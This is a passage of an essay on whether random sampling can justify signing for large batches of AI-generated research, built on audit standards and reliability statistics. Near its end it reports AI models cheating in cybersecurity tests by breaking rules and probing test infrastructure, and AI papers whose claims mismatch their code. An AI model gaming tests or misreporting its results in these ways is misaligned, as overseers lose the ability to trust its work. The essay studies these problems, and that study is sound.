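# Whether spot-checking and sampling can vouch for AI-generated research

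## Signing for work that was only partly checked

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that a body of work meets a stated standard. Auditors sign for company accounts, and laboratory directors sign for test results. The signer answers for all the work but has usually examined only some of it. A batch is the complete, finished set of items that an attestation covers, and sampling assurance is confidence in the whole batch based on checking some of its items. Auditors have a worked-out argument for why sampling assurance is defensible, set out in an American standard that first applied to accounts in 1983.

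AI systems can now write research papers much faster than people can read them. Anyone who has to sign for a large set of these papers is in the same position as an auditor. The auditor's argument for sampling is the obvious one to borrow, but accountants made it for invoices and payments, and research may not satisfy its premises.

### What a signature promises

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies, uses the word "attest" more narrowly. Its *AT Section 101* covers a certified public accountant who issues an examination, a review or a report on agreed-upon procedures about subject matter for which somebody else is responsible.

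An examination offers the most assurance. The accountant seeks reasonable assurance, which the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for public company auditors, calls "a high but not absolute level of assurance" in a comment letter (CAQ 2022). The accountant then gives an opinion on whether the information meets the criteria in all material respects. Audits of financial statements aim for the same level of assurance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance about whether the statements are free of material misstatement due to error or fraud, and then expresses an opinion.

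A review gives only limited assurance, which the board used to call "moderate" assurance. The CAQ thought readers were more likely to misunderstand the level of assurance in a review than in an examination.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant and certain named parties agree on which checks to run, and the accountant runs them and reports the findings. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the accountant gives no overall opinion and no "negative assurance" (a statement that nothing wrong came to light). The named parties are responsible for whether the checks are sufficient, and the report must state that only they may use it.

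Someone who signs for research could be reporting what they found or giving an opinion about the whole batch. "I reran the code behind 60 papers and it worked in 58" reports findings and applies only to those 60 papers. "These papers are sound" is an opinion that also covers papers nobody checked, so the signer needs to explain why the results from the checked papers should hold for the rest.

### Why auditors accept a sample

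The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all of the items in an account to judge some characteristic of the whole account. The board justifies this by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that could follow from a wrong conclusion, without arguing that a sample is as good as a full examination. When that trade-off does not justify accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". The board thinks this seldom happens in auditing. It may well happen more often elsewhere, because a mechanical test can make it easier to check everything and some errors are more dangerous to miss.

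Auditors check some items individually instead of leaving them to the sample. They first set a tolerable misstatement, the largest amount by which an account can be wrong, in combination with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. They may then examine individually any item that could exceed this amount. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large accounting firms and found that all six firms require or encourage their staff to test such items separately. The sample then has to represent only the smaller items, none of which could cause a large error on its own. Auditors can sort items this way because every invoice has an amount on it. Papers have no such figure, so a signer would have to guess which of them could do serious harm if wrong.

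Auditors also test controls, the company's own internal checks, such as requiring a manager to approve a payment before it goes out. For these tests, the limit is a rate of deviations, the cases where the control wasn't followed. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on the sample might tolerate a rate of 5 percent or less, and that 10 percent or more might be reasonable when the auditor also relies on other tests. The equivalent for research is the tolerable error rate, the largest share of flawed items the signer can accept.

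Sampling risk is the risk that the checked items differ from the batch as a whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A sample can make a sound account look bad (incorrect rejection) or a bad account look sound (incorrect acceptance). An incorrect rejection leads the auditor to do more work, which ordinarily corrects the mistake, but an incorrect acceptance gives the auditor no reason to keep looking. The board therefore treats incorrect rejection as a matter of the audit's efficiency and incorrect acceptance as a matter of its effectiveness.

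In the board's illustration, an auditor tests a sample of 60 items with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. Large firms use samples of similar size. Christensen and colleagues calculated samples of 22 to 59 items for tests of controls, based on inputs the firms reported and with no deviations expected.

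The number 60 does not carry straight over to research, because the illustration concerns controls, and a failed control is not necessarily an error in the accounts. A payment that lacks the required approval may still be proper. The PCAOB therefore expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than deviations, so an auditor who tolerates missing approvals on 5 percent of payments is tolerating a lower rate of wrong payments. A signer who counts flawed papers is counting the errors themselves, so tolerating a 5 percent rate means accepting flaws in 5 percent of papers.

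Nor does an audit sample usually work alone. An appendix to AS 2315 relates the sample to the rest of the audit with a simple product:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk the auditor will accept that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement survives the whole audit. IR is the account's susceptibility to such an error in the absence of controls, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it too. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance that the auditor can then allow for the sample. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5 percent, sets IR at its maximum of 1, and puts CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent. Then TD = 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent. The auditor can allow the sample a one-in-three chance of missing an error of that size because the controls or the other tests may catch it. If the auditor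 doesn't rely on either, CR and AP are both 1 and TD drops to 5 percent.

Firms do use this freedom. One firm surveyed by Christensen and colleagues accepts a confidence level of 30 percent for a sample of transactions when the other evidence is strong, but requires 95 percent when it is weak. The PCAOB warns auditors against adopting risk levels from sampling in other fields, because an audit contains many interrelated tests. For the same reason, other fields should not adopt risk levels from auditing. A signer who has only the papers to go on must get all the assurance from the sample, and so cannot cite small audit samples as a precedent.

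### The risk that a larger sample leaves untouched

Nonsampling risk covers every other way a check can mislead. The PCAOB describes two of these. The auditor may choose a procedure that cannot find the error in question. For example, writing to customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will not reveal a debt that nobody recorded. The auditor may also examine a document that contains a misstatement and fail to recognise it. Checking every item in the same way would not fix either problem.

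The board says that adequate planning and supervision, together with the proper conduct of a firm's audit practice, can reduce this risk to "a negligible level". AS 2315 gives no figure to support this claim and no method for a firm to check whether it has succeeded. Yet the product above depends on the claim, because it assumes, according to a footnote to the appendix, that nonsampling risk is negligible given the firm's quality controls.

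An amendment to this paragraph, number .11, takes effect on 15 December 2026 but does not change the claim. The PCAOB (2024) revised the last sentence to refer to the proper conduct of "a firm's audit" instead of "a firm's audit practice", and removed a cross-reference to AS 1110, a standard it is rescinding. The board lists the edit as a "conforming amendment", meaning one that follows from QC 1000, its new standard on how firms manage quality.

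The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, recorded a one-year postponement of QC 1000 from December 2025, with no change to the text, in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2025). In September 2026 the board relaxed parts of QC 1000 but kept the new date (PCAOB, 2026). *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the SEC's final approval in early November. An earlier version of paragraph .11, which the PCAOB keeps on its website, contains the same sentence with a different cross-reference.

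The claim is at least plausible for ordinary audit work. A trained person seldom makes a mistake when comparing an invoice with a delivery note, and a supervisor can repeat the comparison. Judging whether a proof holds, or whether an analysis supports its conclusion, is much harder, and supervision helps only if the supervisor can make that judgment.

### Random samples and spot checks

A sample supports a statement about the batch only if the signer chose it properly. The PCAOB asks auditors to select items so that every item has a chance of being chosen and the sample can be expected to be representative. For tests of transactions, it accepts both random selection and "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items by hand without a deliberate pattern. Christensen and colleagues point out that only random selection lets the auditor quantify sampling risk. They found that five of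 the six firms permit haphazard selection in tests of controls and that only one of those five requires a larger sample when it is used, although there is some evidence that auditors struggle to pick unbiased samples by hand.

A spot check examines items chosen by judgment or convenience. It can be the better way to find problems, since an experienced checker looks where they are likely, but it gives no statistical estimate for the rest of the batch. *Sampling Plans for Quality Audits*, a presentation by Ombu Enterprises, makes the same point about what it calls judgement samples, which rely on the audit team's knowledge and experience. A signer who reads the 60 papers closest to their own field learns about those papers but can't use them to estimate the quality of the rest.

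The list the signer samples from also matters. An auditor cannot find missing entries by sampling recorded ones, and must sample from another source where the missing ones would appear. Likewise, randomly sampling finished papers will not reveal experiments that the AI system ran but left out.

### A batch of 700 papers

AI-generated research here means papers, proofs, analyses and literature reviews whose content came mainly from an AI system. It excludes papers that a researcher wrote and an AI system polished. There is already more of it than institutions can read. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, notes that in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a large preprint server, began rejecting survey articles that had not passed peer review.

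Ma's explanation is that AI has made a plausible paper easy to produce but not comparably easy to check, because a reader still has to find the central claims, recover the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This strengthens the case for sampling, since the cost of examining everything is one side of the PCAOB's trade-off. But Ma adds that the labour of writing a paper used to act as a rough filter, because few people would spend months on something worthless. In the terms of the audit formula, that labour provided a little evidence about quality before anyone opened the paper. Without it, more of the assurance has to come from the sample.

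Suppose an AI system has produced 700 papers, roughly the size of OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts, and one person must sign for all of them. At a day per paper, reading them all properly would take close to three years. The signer has time for only 60, or about three months of work, so they draw 60 at random, read them, find nothing wrong and consider signing. Under the 5 percent limit from the PCAOB's illustration, they could be signing for as many as 35 flawed papers, most or all of them among the 640 that nobody has read.

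### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for signing runs as follows.

1. A random sample puts a bound on the share of flawed items in the batch, and a share that small does tolerable harm.
2. The error rate that the signer finds applies to the work that the signer is signing for.
3. The batch contains no linked errors (errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause or because one item relies on another) of a sort that would defeat the check.
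4. The errors are of kinds that the checking procedure was built to find.
5. The signer recognises an error on seeing it.

Therefore the signer may attest to all 700 papers after reading 60.

The first premise combines a statistical claim with a judgment about harm that cannot be derived from the statistics. Thirty-five papers that recommend the wrong dose of a drug could do more harm than thirty-five with a wrong constant in an appendix.

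The second condition is easy to satisfy when the signer samples from the finished batch, but the signer has to assume it holds when relying on a record from earlier batches or from an earlier version of the AI system.

Auditors already have some sense of the third. The PCAOB tells them to consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as the count, including whether each came from carelessness or from a misunderstanding of instructions. A careless slip may happen only once, but a clerk who has misunderstood an instruction will probably repeat the mistake wherever the instruction applies. One expert told Christensen and colleagues that the firm typically does not enlarge a sample after finding a deviation, because a larger sample would probably turn up more deviations.

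Premises 4 and 5 correspond to the board's two sources of nonsampling risk, the unsuitable procedure and the unrecognised misstatement. An auditor who follows AS 2315 assumes that good management ensures both premises hold. A signer of AI-generated research can express premise 5 as a detection probability, d, which is the chance that a checker who examines a flawed item notices the flaw. Treating nonsampling risk as negligible means assuming, among other things, that d is close to 1.

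Reading more papers does not raise a low d. A signer who notices only half of the visible flaws would eliminate sampling risk by reading all 700 papers, but would still approve about half of the flawed ones.

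## What a clean sample shows about a batch

A clean sample is one in which the signer found no flaw. How much it shows about the batch depends on how many papers the signer read and how well they read them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking much the same two questions of any medical trial that reports no side effects. The number of papers is easier to deal with, so the bounds below assume for now that the checker is perfect, with a detection probability of 1. Real checkers miss flaws, so these bounds are the best a signer could hope for.

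### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the papers in a very large batch is flawed. A paper drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, two papers are both sound with probability (1 − p)², and n papers are all sound with probability

(1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of the papers in a batch are flawed, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no flawed papers is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance rises to 0.99^60, or about 55 percent, so the sample will be clean more often than not.

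To get an upper bound, the signer runs the formula backwards and looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event. Set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. For 60 papers, the rule gives an upper bound of 5 percent. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 4.87 percent for 60 papers. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials.

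The error rate may be far lower than the bound, so the bound should not be read as an estimate of it. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance has companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are.

A 95 percent confidence level means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a random sample of that size would turn up at least one flaw at least 95 times in 100. This describes how the method performs, not the probability that the error rate is below the bound.

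### Sixty papers out of 700

The formula assumes an infinite batch, where removing one paper doesn't change the share of flawed papers in the rest. In a real, finite batch, each sound paper the signer sets aside slightly raises the share of flawed papers among those left, which makes a sample a little more informative. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives confidence bounds and sample sizes for sampling from a finite batch. The calculation for a clean sample is short enough to do by hand.

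The signer reads 60 papers and leaves 640 unread. If the batch contains D flawed papers, the first of them is among the unread ones with probability 640/700. Given that, the second is too with probability 639/699, and so on:

P(no flaw found) = 640/700 × 639/699 × 638/698 × … (D factors)

The product is 5.3 percent when D is 32 and 4.8 percent when D is 33, so at 95 percent confidence the signer can rule out 33 or more flawed papers, but not 32. That is slightly lower than the 35 that a flat 5 percent limit implies. All 32 would be among the unread papers and would make up one in twenty of them.

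Now suppose the signer wants to rule out seven or more flawed papers, which is 1 percent of the batch. The number of readings, n, has to satisfy

(700 − n)/700 × (699 − n)/699 × … × (694 − n)/694 ≤ 0.05

At 242 readings the product is 5.05 percent, and at 243 it is 4.97 percent, so the answer is 243. If the batch were endless, the condition would be 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, and therefore 299 readings. At a day per paper, the signer has gone from three months of work to about a year. The same steps give the figures for other limits, always at 95 percent confidence and with no flaw found:

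| Flawed papers to rule out | Share of the batch | Readings, batch of 700 | Readings, endless batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or more | 5% | 57 | 59 |
| 14 or more | 2% | 134 | 149 |
| 7 or more | 1% | 243 | 299 |
| 1 or more | 0.14% | 665 | 2,096 |

Sampling saves a lot of work in the first row and almost none in the last. A single flawed paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the pile, so a signer who wants 95 percent confidence that there isn't one has to read 95 percent of it.

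A signer might prefer a more direct figure, such as the probability that the whole batch is sound. That probability depends on both the sample and what the signer believed before opening the first paper. If the signer had no idea and treated every number of flawed papers from 0 to 700 as equally likely, then after 60 clean papers the probability that the other 640 are all sound is 61/701, or about 9 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about 29 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that supposedly neutral starting points can conflict in this way and recommends using whatever real information exists. For AI-generated research, the obvious information is how often the same system went wrong before, which comes from outside the batch.

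### Inside the batch and outside it

The bound of 32 needs very few assumptions. The 700 papers are finished, and each one is either flawed or sound. The only randomness in the calculation is in the signer's draw, so the nature and cause of the flaws don't matter. Suppose 33 papers are wrong because they all used the same corrupted dataset. A random sample of 60 would miss all of them 4.8 percent of the time, as often as it would miss 33 unrelated slips. The bound holds even if someone planted the flaws on purpose, as long as they couldn't predict the draw. Linked errors can make a set of flawed papers more damaging, but they don't change the bound on how many there are.

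The bound holds only if the signer closes the batch before drawing from it and draws at random from the full list. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, thought an estimate from a sample chosen by judgment was "worth no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report".

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, also distinguished enumerative from analytic studies, and the case for sampling assurance depends on this distinction. An enumerative study describes a finished set of things, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to learn what that shipload is worth. An analytic study is a basis for acting on the process behind the things, as when a farmer compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next year. Deming tells the two apart by imagining that everything has been examined. Assaying the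 entire shipload would settle its value, within the limits of the assay, but inspecting everything a factory made last week would not settle what it will make next week.

Deming argued that a statistician can make the sampling error in an enumerative study as small as the budget allows, but that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because there are no data on future conditions. He quoted a large airline's letter promising that nine aircraft would have had 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service, and asked how past tests could cover all future conditions.

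Vouching for 700 finished papers is an enumerative task because it concerns only those papers. Claiming that the AI system writes sound papers, or saying anything about the next 700, is analytic because it goes beyond the batch. A perfect checker who read the entire batch would know how many of its papers were flawed, but still could not vouch for the next one.

A signer can easily cross this line without noticing, for example by reading 60 papers in March and citing the result for papers the system writes in April, or by reading only 30 papers this time because the last batch was clean. The 299 in the table is a subtler case. For the finished batch, it is a more cautious sample size than 243. It is also the number of clean papers that would put the AI system's own error rate below 1 percent, but only if the system produces flaws at a constant rate and independently from one paper to the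 next. Conclusions about a finished batch based on a random draw require neither condition.

Engineers who certify software face the same difficulty when they rely on a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguished two possible errors in that reasoning: the sample may misrepresent the earlier products, or the new product may differ from them in some way that matters. A larger sample reduces only the first error, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

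Recent work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, quantifies how much the outside assumptions matter. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, developers split the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use while developers could still certify, at 97.5 percent confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by one method and 185 by another. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10.

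Both results also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. A signer who applies a clean result from one batch to another makes a similar assumption, which needs its own evidence.

### Failures too rare to test for

Under the rule of three, the number of clean papers needed rises in inverse proportion to the tolerable error rate. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean papers, or about 12 years of reading at one paper per working day. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 papers, or roughly 1,200 years.

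Aviation engineers reached this limit long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for flight-control software: no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail about once in ten billion hours. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require more than one failure, so the test would take even longer.

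Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of a billion more. If an AI system's error rate is steady, the same result applies to its papers. A signer who starts out knowing nothing about the system and finds 60 papers clean should give about an even chance that the next 60 are clean.

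Prior belief can fill the gap, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, but the engineers can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe that the program meets the requirement before the test begins.

Engineers have also tried fixing each fault as it appears, tracking how much rarer failures become, and projecting that trend forward. Littlewood and Strigini give data from one command and control system whose reliability improved slowly. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused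 an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend of this type to an experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it met the flight standard, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Whether testing can work depends on how long each test takes compared with how often the system has to act, so there is no fixed number below which testing fails. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which acts only once a month, and which engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their first paper, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct.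 Research is hard to test in both respects, because each test takes a day of expert reading and the same expert has to serve as the oracle.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied similar arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, and objected to the view that such tests are close to worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, is almost 14 times more likely if the model misbehaves on 0.5 percent of prompts than if it misbehaves on 1 percent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times more likely at a rate of 0.05 percent than at 0.1 percent. The same test is therefore good for assessing common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

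By the same method, a sample of 60 clean papers is about 1.35 times as likely at an error rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. A signer who began undecided between those two rates should still be close to undecided after three months of reading.

### Forecasting from near-failures

Counting only failures loses information, because an item that passed may have come close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used near-failures to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a test, such as an AI model giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Putting a query to the model once gives only a yes or a no, but repeating it many times gives an estimate of its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted answer. Many queries that look harmless turn out to have a small chance of producing it.

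They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. In this pattern, known as a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

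The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, with aψ + b as the log of the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line to where aψ + b = log(1/n) gives the score that one query in n exceeds, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected top score by the same amount. With 1,000 test queries, developers can measure how the score rises from the worst 1 percent to the worst 0.1 percent and project the score of the worst query in 100,000.

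Jones and colleagues checked the projections against larger sets of queries. In the chemical and biological misuse experiments, they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent of all forecasts were too low. The experiments covered query sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, whereas finding zero failures in 900 queries only gives a bound of about 1 in 300 and no information about rarer failures.

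This extrapolation assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if people adapt their requests to the model. It also assumes that the test is large enough for the straight-line relationship to hold. Because the fit uses only ten values, an unusual test set can skew it. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. In Deming's terms, the extrapolation is an analytic study, even though it starts from a sample.

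The method also needs a score for every item, which a signer reading papers doesn't have. Jones and colleagues could often compute the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, or search its answers for a telltale word such as "bleach". To score research the same way, the signer would have the AI system write each paper a hundred times and count the flawed versions, which would require someone to check them all. The approach might suit errors that a program can recognise, such as a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. For errors such as a mistaken step in an argument, it would greatly increase the reading that sampling was supposed to reduce.

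### How often and how badly

Even a tight bound on the number of flawed papers doesn't show that the harm they cause is tolerable. Two batches of 700 papers could each contain seven flawed ones. In batch A, all seven flaws are trivial, such as a mislabelled axis or a wrong date in a reference. In batch B, six are trivial, but the seventh flawed paper concludes that a drug is safe to take with a common blood thinner when the combination causes fatal bleeding.

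Both batches have an error rate of 1 percent, so a random sample of 60 papers from either has about a 53 percent chance of being clean, and the signer would make the same statement about both. The chance that the drug paper goes unread is 640/700, or 91 percent. If the signer reads 243 papers, that chance is still 65 percent.

If at most 32 papers are flawed and no flaw can do more than some amount of harm h, the total harm is at most 32 × h. The sample provides the limit of 32, but not h. Auditors can get h from the ledger. If a signer doesn't know the most harm one bad paper could do, they can't put a limit on the harm from the batch, however good the sample looks.

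One reply is to check some items individually, as auditors do. Under paragraph .21 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, they do this for any item where, in their judgment, accepting some sampling risk is not justified. The signer of batch B would read the drug paper and all others on which lives might depend, and sample the rest.

This is good advice, and it is easy to follow when a paper's importance is obvious from the start, as with one on drug interactions. But a signer who spends 20 of the 60 readings on critical papers has only 40 left for the other 680. A clean result is then consistent with as many as 47 flawed papers among those 680, up from 32 in the whole batch. Reading the critical papers is probably worth that added uncertainty about the rest.

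The harder problem is that the importance of a research result often becomes known only later, because it depends on what other people do with the result. An auditor, by contrast, can see the amount on an invoice on the day of the audit. A measurement of how a plastic reacts with a solvent looks minor until a manufacturer relies on it to package an injectable drug, and a small lemma matters much more once fifty proofs depend on it. If the signer doesn't pick out such a paper, it goes into the ordinary pile, where it has a 40 in 680 chance (about 6 percent) of being read.

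A signature is meant to save readers from having to check the paper themselves. If the signer answers that whoever relies on the paper later should check it first, readers still have to do that work. Such a check is sensible, though, for a drug company about to act on a single result.

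## Whether the error rate is stable enough to estimate

A signer who keeps receiving new batches can combine the samples from all of them if the error rate is the same in every batch. Five clean samples of 60 make 300 clean papers, just over the 299 needed to put the AI system's error rate below 1 percent. But if the system changed before the fifth batch, only the last 60 of those papers came from the current system.

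### What a stable rate is

An error rate depends on the process that produces the work, the kind of task, and the standard for what counts as an error. The rate is stable if all three stay the same from one batch to the next, so that a paper in the new batch is as likely to be flawed as one in the old batch. For AI-generated research, the process includes the model version, its prompts, the tools and sources it can use, and the people who steer it.

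A stable error rate can still be high. A signer knows to refuse work from a system that gets 30 percent of its papers wrong every month. A system that gets 1 percent wrong in March and 12 percent in April is much more accurate on average, but its March rate is a poor predictor of its April rate.

A stable error rate is also different from repeatable output. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, yet the share of sixes is steady over many rolls. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question can still have an error rate that jumps when the questions change.

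Comparing samples is a weak way to tell whether an error rate has changed. Suppose a sample of 60 papers from March contains no flawed papers and a sample of 60 from April contains four. If the rate had stayed the same, all four would fall in the April sample about 6 percent of the time, so the signer couldn't conclude by the usual 5 percent standard that the rate had changed. Five flawed papers in April would meet that standard, but even if the true rate had risen to 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain five or more only about 18 percent of the time. The signer needs another reason to think the rate has held, and the most obvious is knowing that nothing relevant has changed.

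### Programs that auditors test once

Auditors already reason this way about software. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls together with its accounts, covers controls that run entirely by computer, such as a program that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order and a delivery record. The auditor tests the program once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip the test and conclude that the program still works, but must verify that it hasn't changed since the baseline. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective and continue to be tested.

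The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and justifies it by saying that fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". Compact's *Benchmarking IT application controls*, a 2008 guide for companies that use SAP business software, adds that such a control is normally a system setting that acts on every transaction. If the program blocks one invoice for exceeding the order price by 10 percent, it will block the next such invoice too. One test can therefore cover every case that the program treats alike. A clerk who matches invoices by hand may be less careful when tired, so auditors have to sample the clerk's work. For controls that are partly manual, Compact recommends testing the manual part every year.

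Even ordinary software can stop working without anyone changing the program. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a separate table of rates. It also describes a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and is no longer effective once credits, which are negative, start to appear. The auditor therefore has to set a new baseline from time to time. The PCAOB doesn't fix an interval, but Compact suggests three years, or sooner after a significant change.

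AS 2201 requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from the absence of misstatements, so they can't skip the check for changes just because the accounts look right. Similarly, several clean samples give a signer evidence about the papers but don't show that the model and its prompts stayed the same.

### Whether a language model qualifies

A language model is also a program, but one test of it cannot stand for a whole class of cases. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a sound analysis on one run and a flawed one on the next. Operators can make the answer to a given prompt more repeatable by lowering a setting called temperature, but they still won't know which other prompts the model will handle equally well. An auditor can tell from the invoice program's rules which invoices it will treat alike, but a signer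 cannot work out from a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which research questions resemble the one in the test.

In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for technical teams at audit firms, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, recommends testing AI tools on diverse cases because it can be hard to predict where they will do badly. This testing gives a firm an error rate rather than one decisive result. That rate could still apply to later work if the other conditions of the PCAOB's rule held.

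The requirement that the program has not changed is the easiest to meet, at least when the signer runs a fixed copy of the model. But many models run on their developers' computers, where the developers can update them. The PCAOB considers purchased software especially suitable for benchmarking when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the source code. That reasoning doesn't apply if the vendor changes the software while customers are using it. The FRC tells firms to monitor third-party updates and to control whether and how those updates reach their tools.

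Some updates clearly change a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Others may change little. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, each from 475 runs. The largest gap is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if the runs are independent, so all three versions could have the same underlying rate. A signer can't tell from the version number which kind of update a model has received. According to The Decoder,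 AISI found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model as well as on its raw capability, so a new version that seems no more capable could still behave differently.

Like the interest-rate table, prompts and tools sit outside the model but affect what it produces. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect of prompts on 22 models by giving each one 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter wording cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating also took a different form, as models searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more. A signer who learns that the prompts have been improved therefore can't assume that the error rate is no higher than before.

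The FRC draws a similar lesson for audit tools. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm may get less confidence from testing the tool centrally, and a more extensive review of its output may be appropriate. The guidance has firms certify a tool for a particular use, and gives several reasons to certify it again:

- an update to its components or inputs that materially alters its performance;
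- a materially different use;
- problems with its performance;
- relevant changes to standards or policies;
- the passage of time.

This is close to the logic of AS 2201, with a set of tests in place of the single test.

The FRC says that review may be less extensive when a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it. It lists five kinds of deficient output from language models (fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies), but sets no numerical limit on them and leaves both their number and their importance to professional judgement. It expects reviewers to be competent to spot these deficiencies and alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also says reviewers may sometimes need to form an independent view, for example by reading the original document to check an AI summary. A signer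 can check an AI-written literature review this way, but a new result often has no original to compare it with.

### How much measured rates vary

Studies of AI-generated research show how far the error rate can move when the system changes. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) used an AI coding agent to check 144 AI-generated papers against their code. The agent treated every numerical result and figure label as a separate claim, looked for contradictions between the paper and the code, and ran the code when it needed more evidence. The paper counts any mismatch between the described and actual method, or the reported and actual results, as fabrication, so the term includes unintentional bugs. Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0 percent, classed 21.2 percent as fabricated and could not settle the other 28.8 percent.

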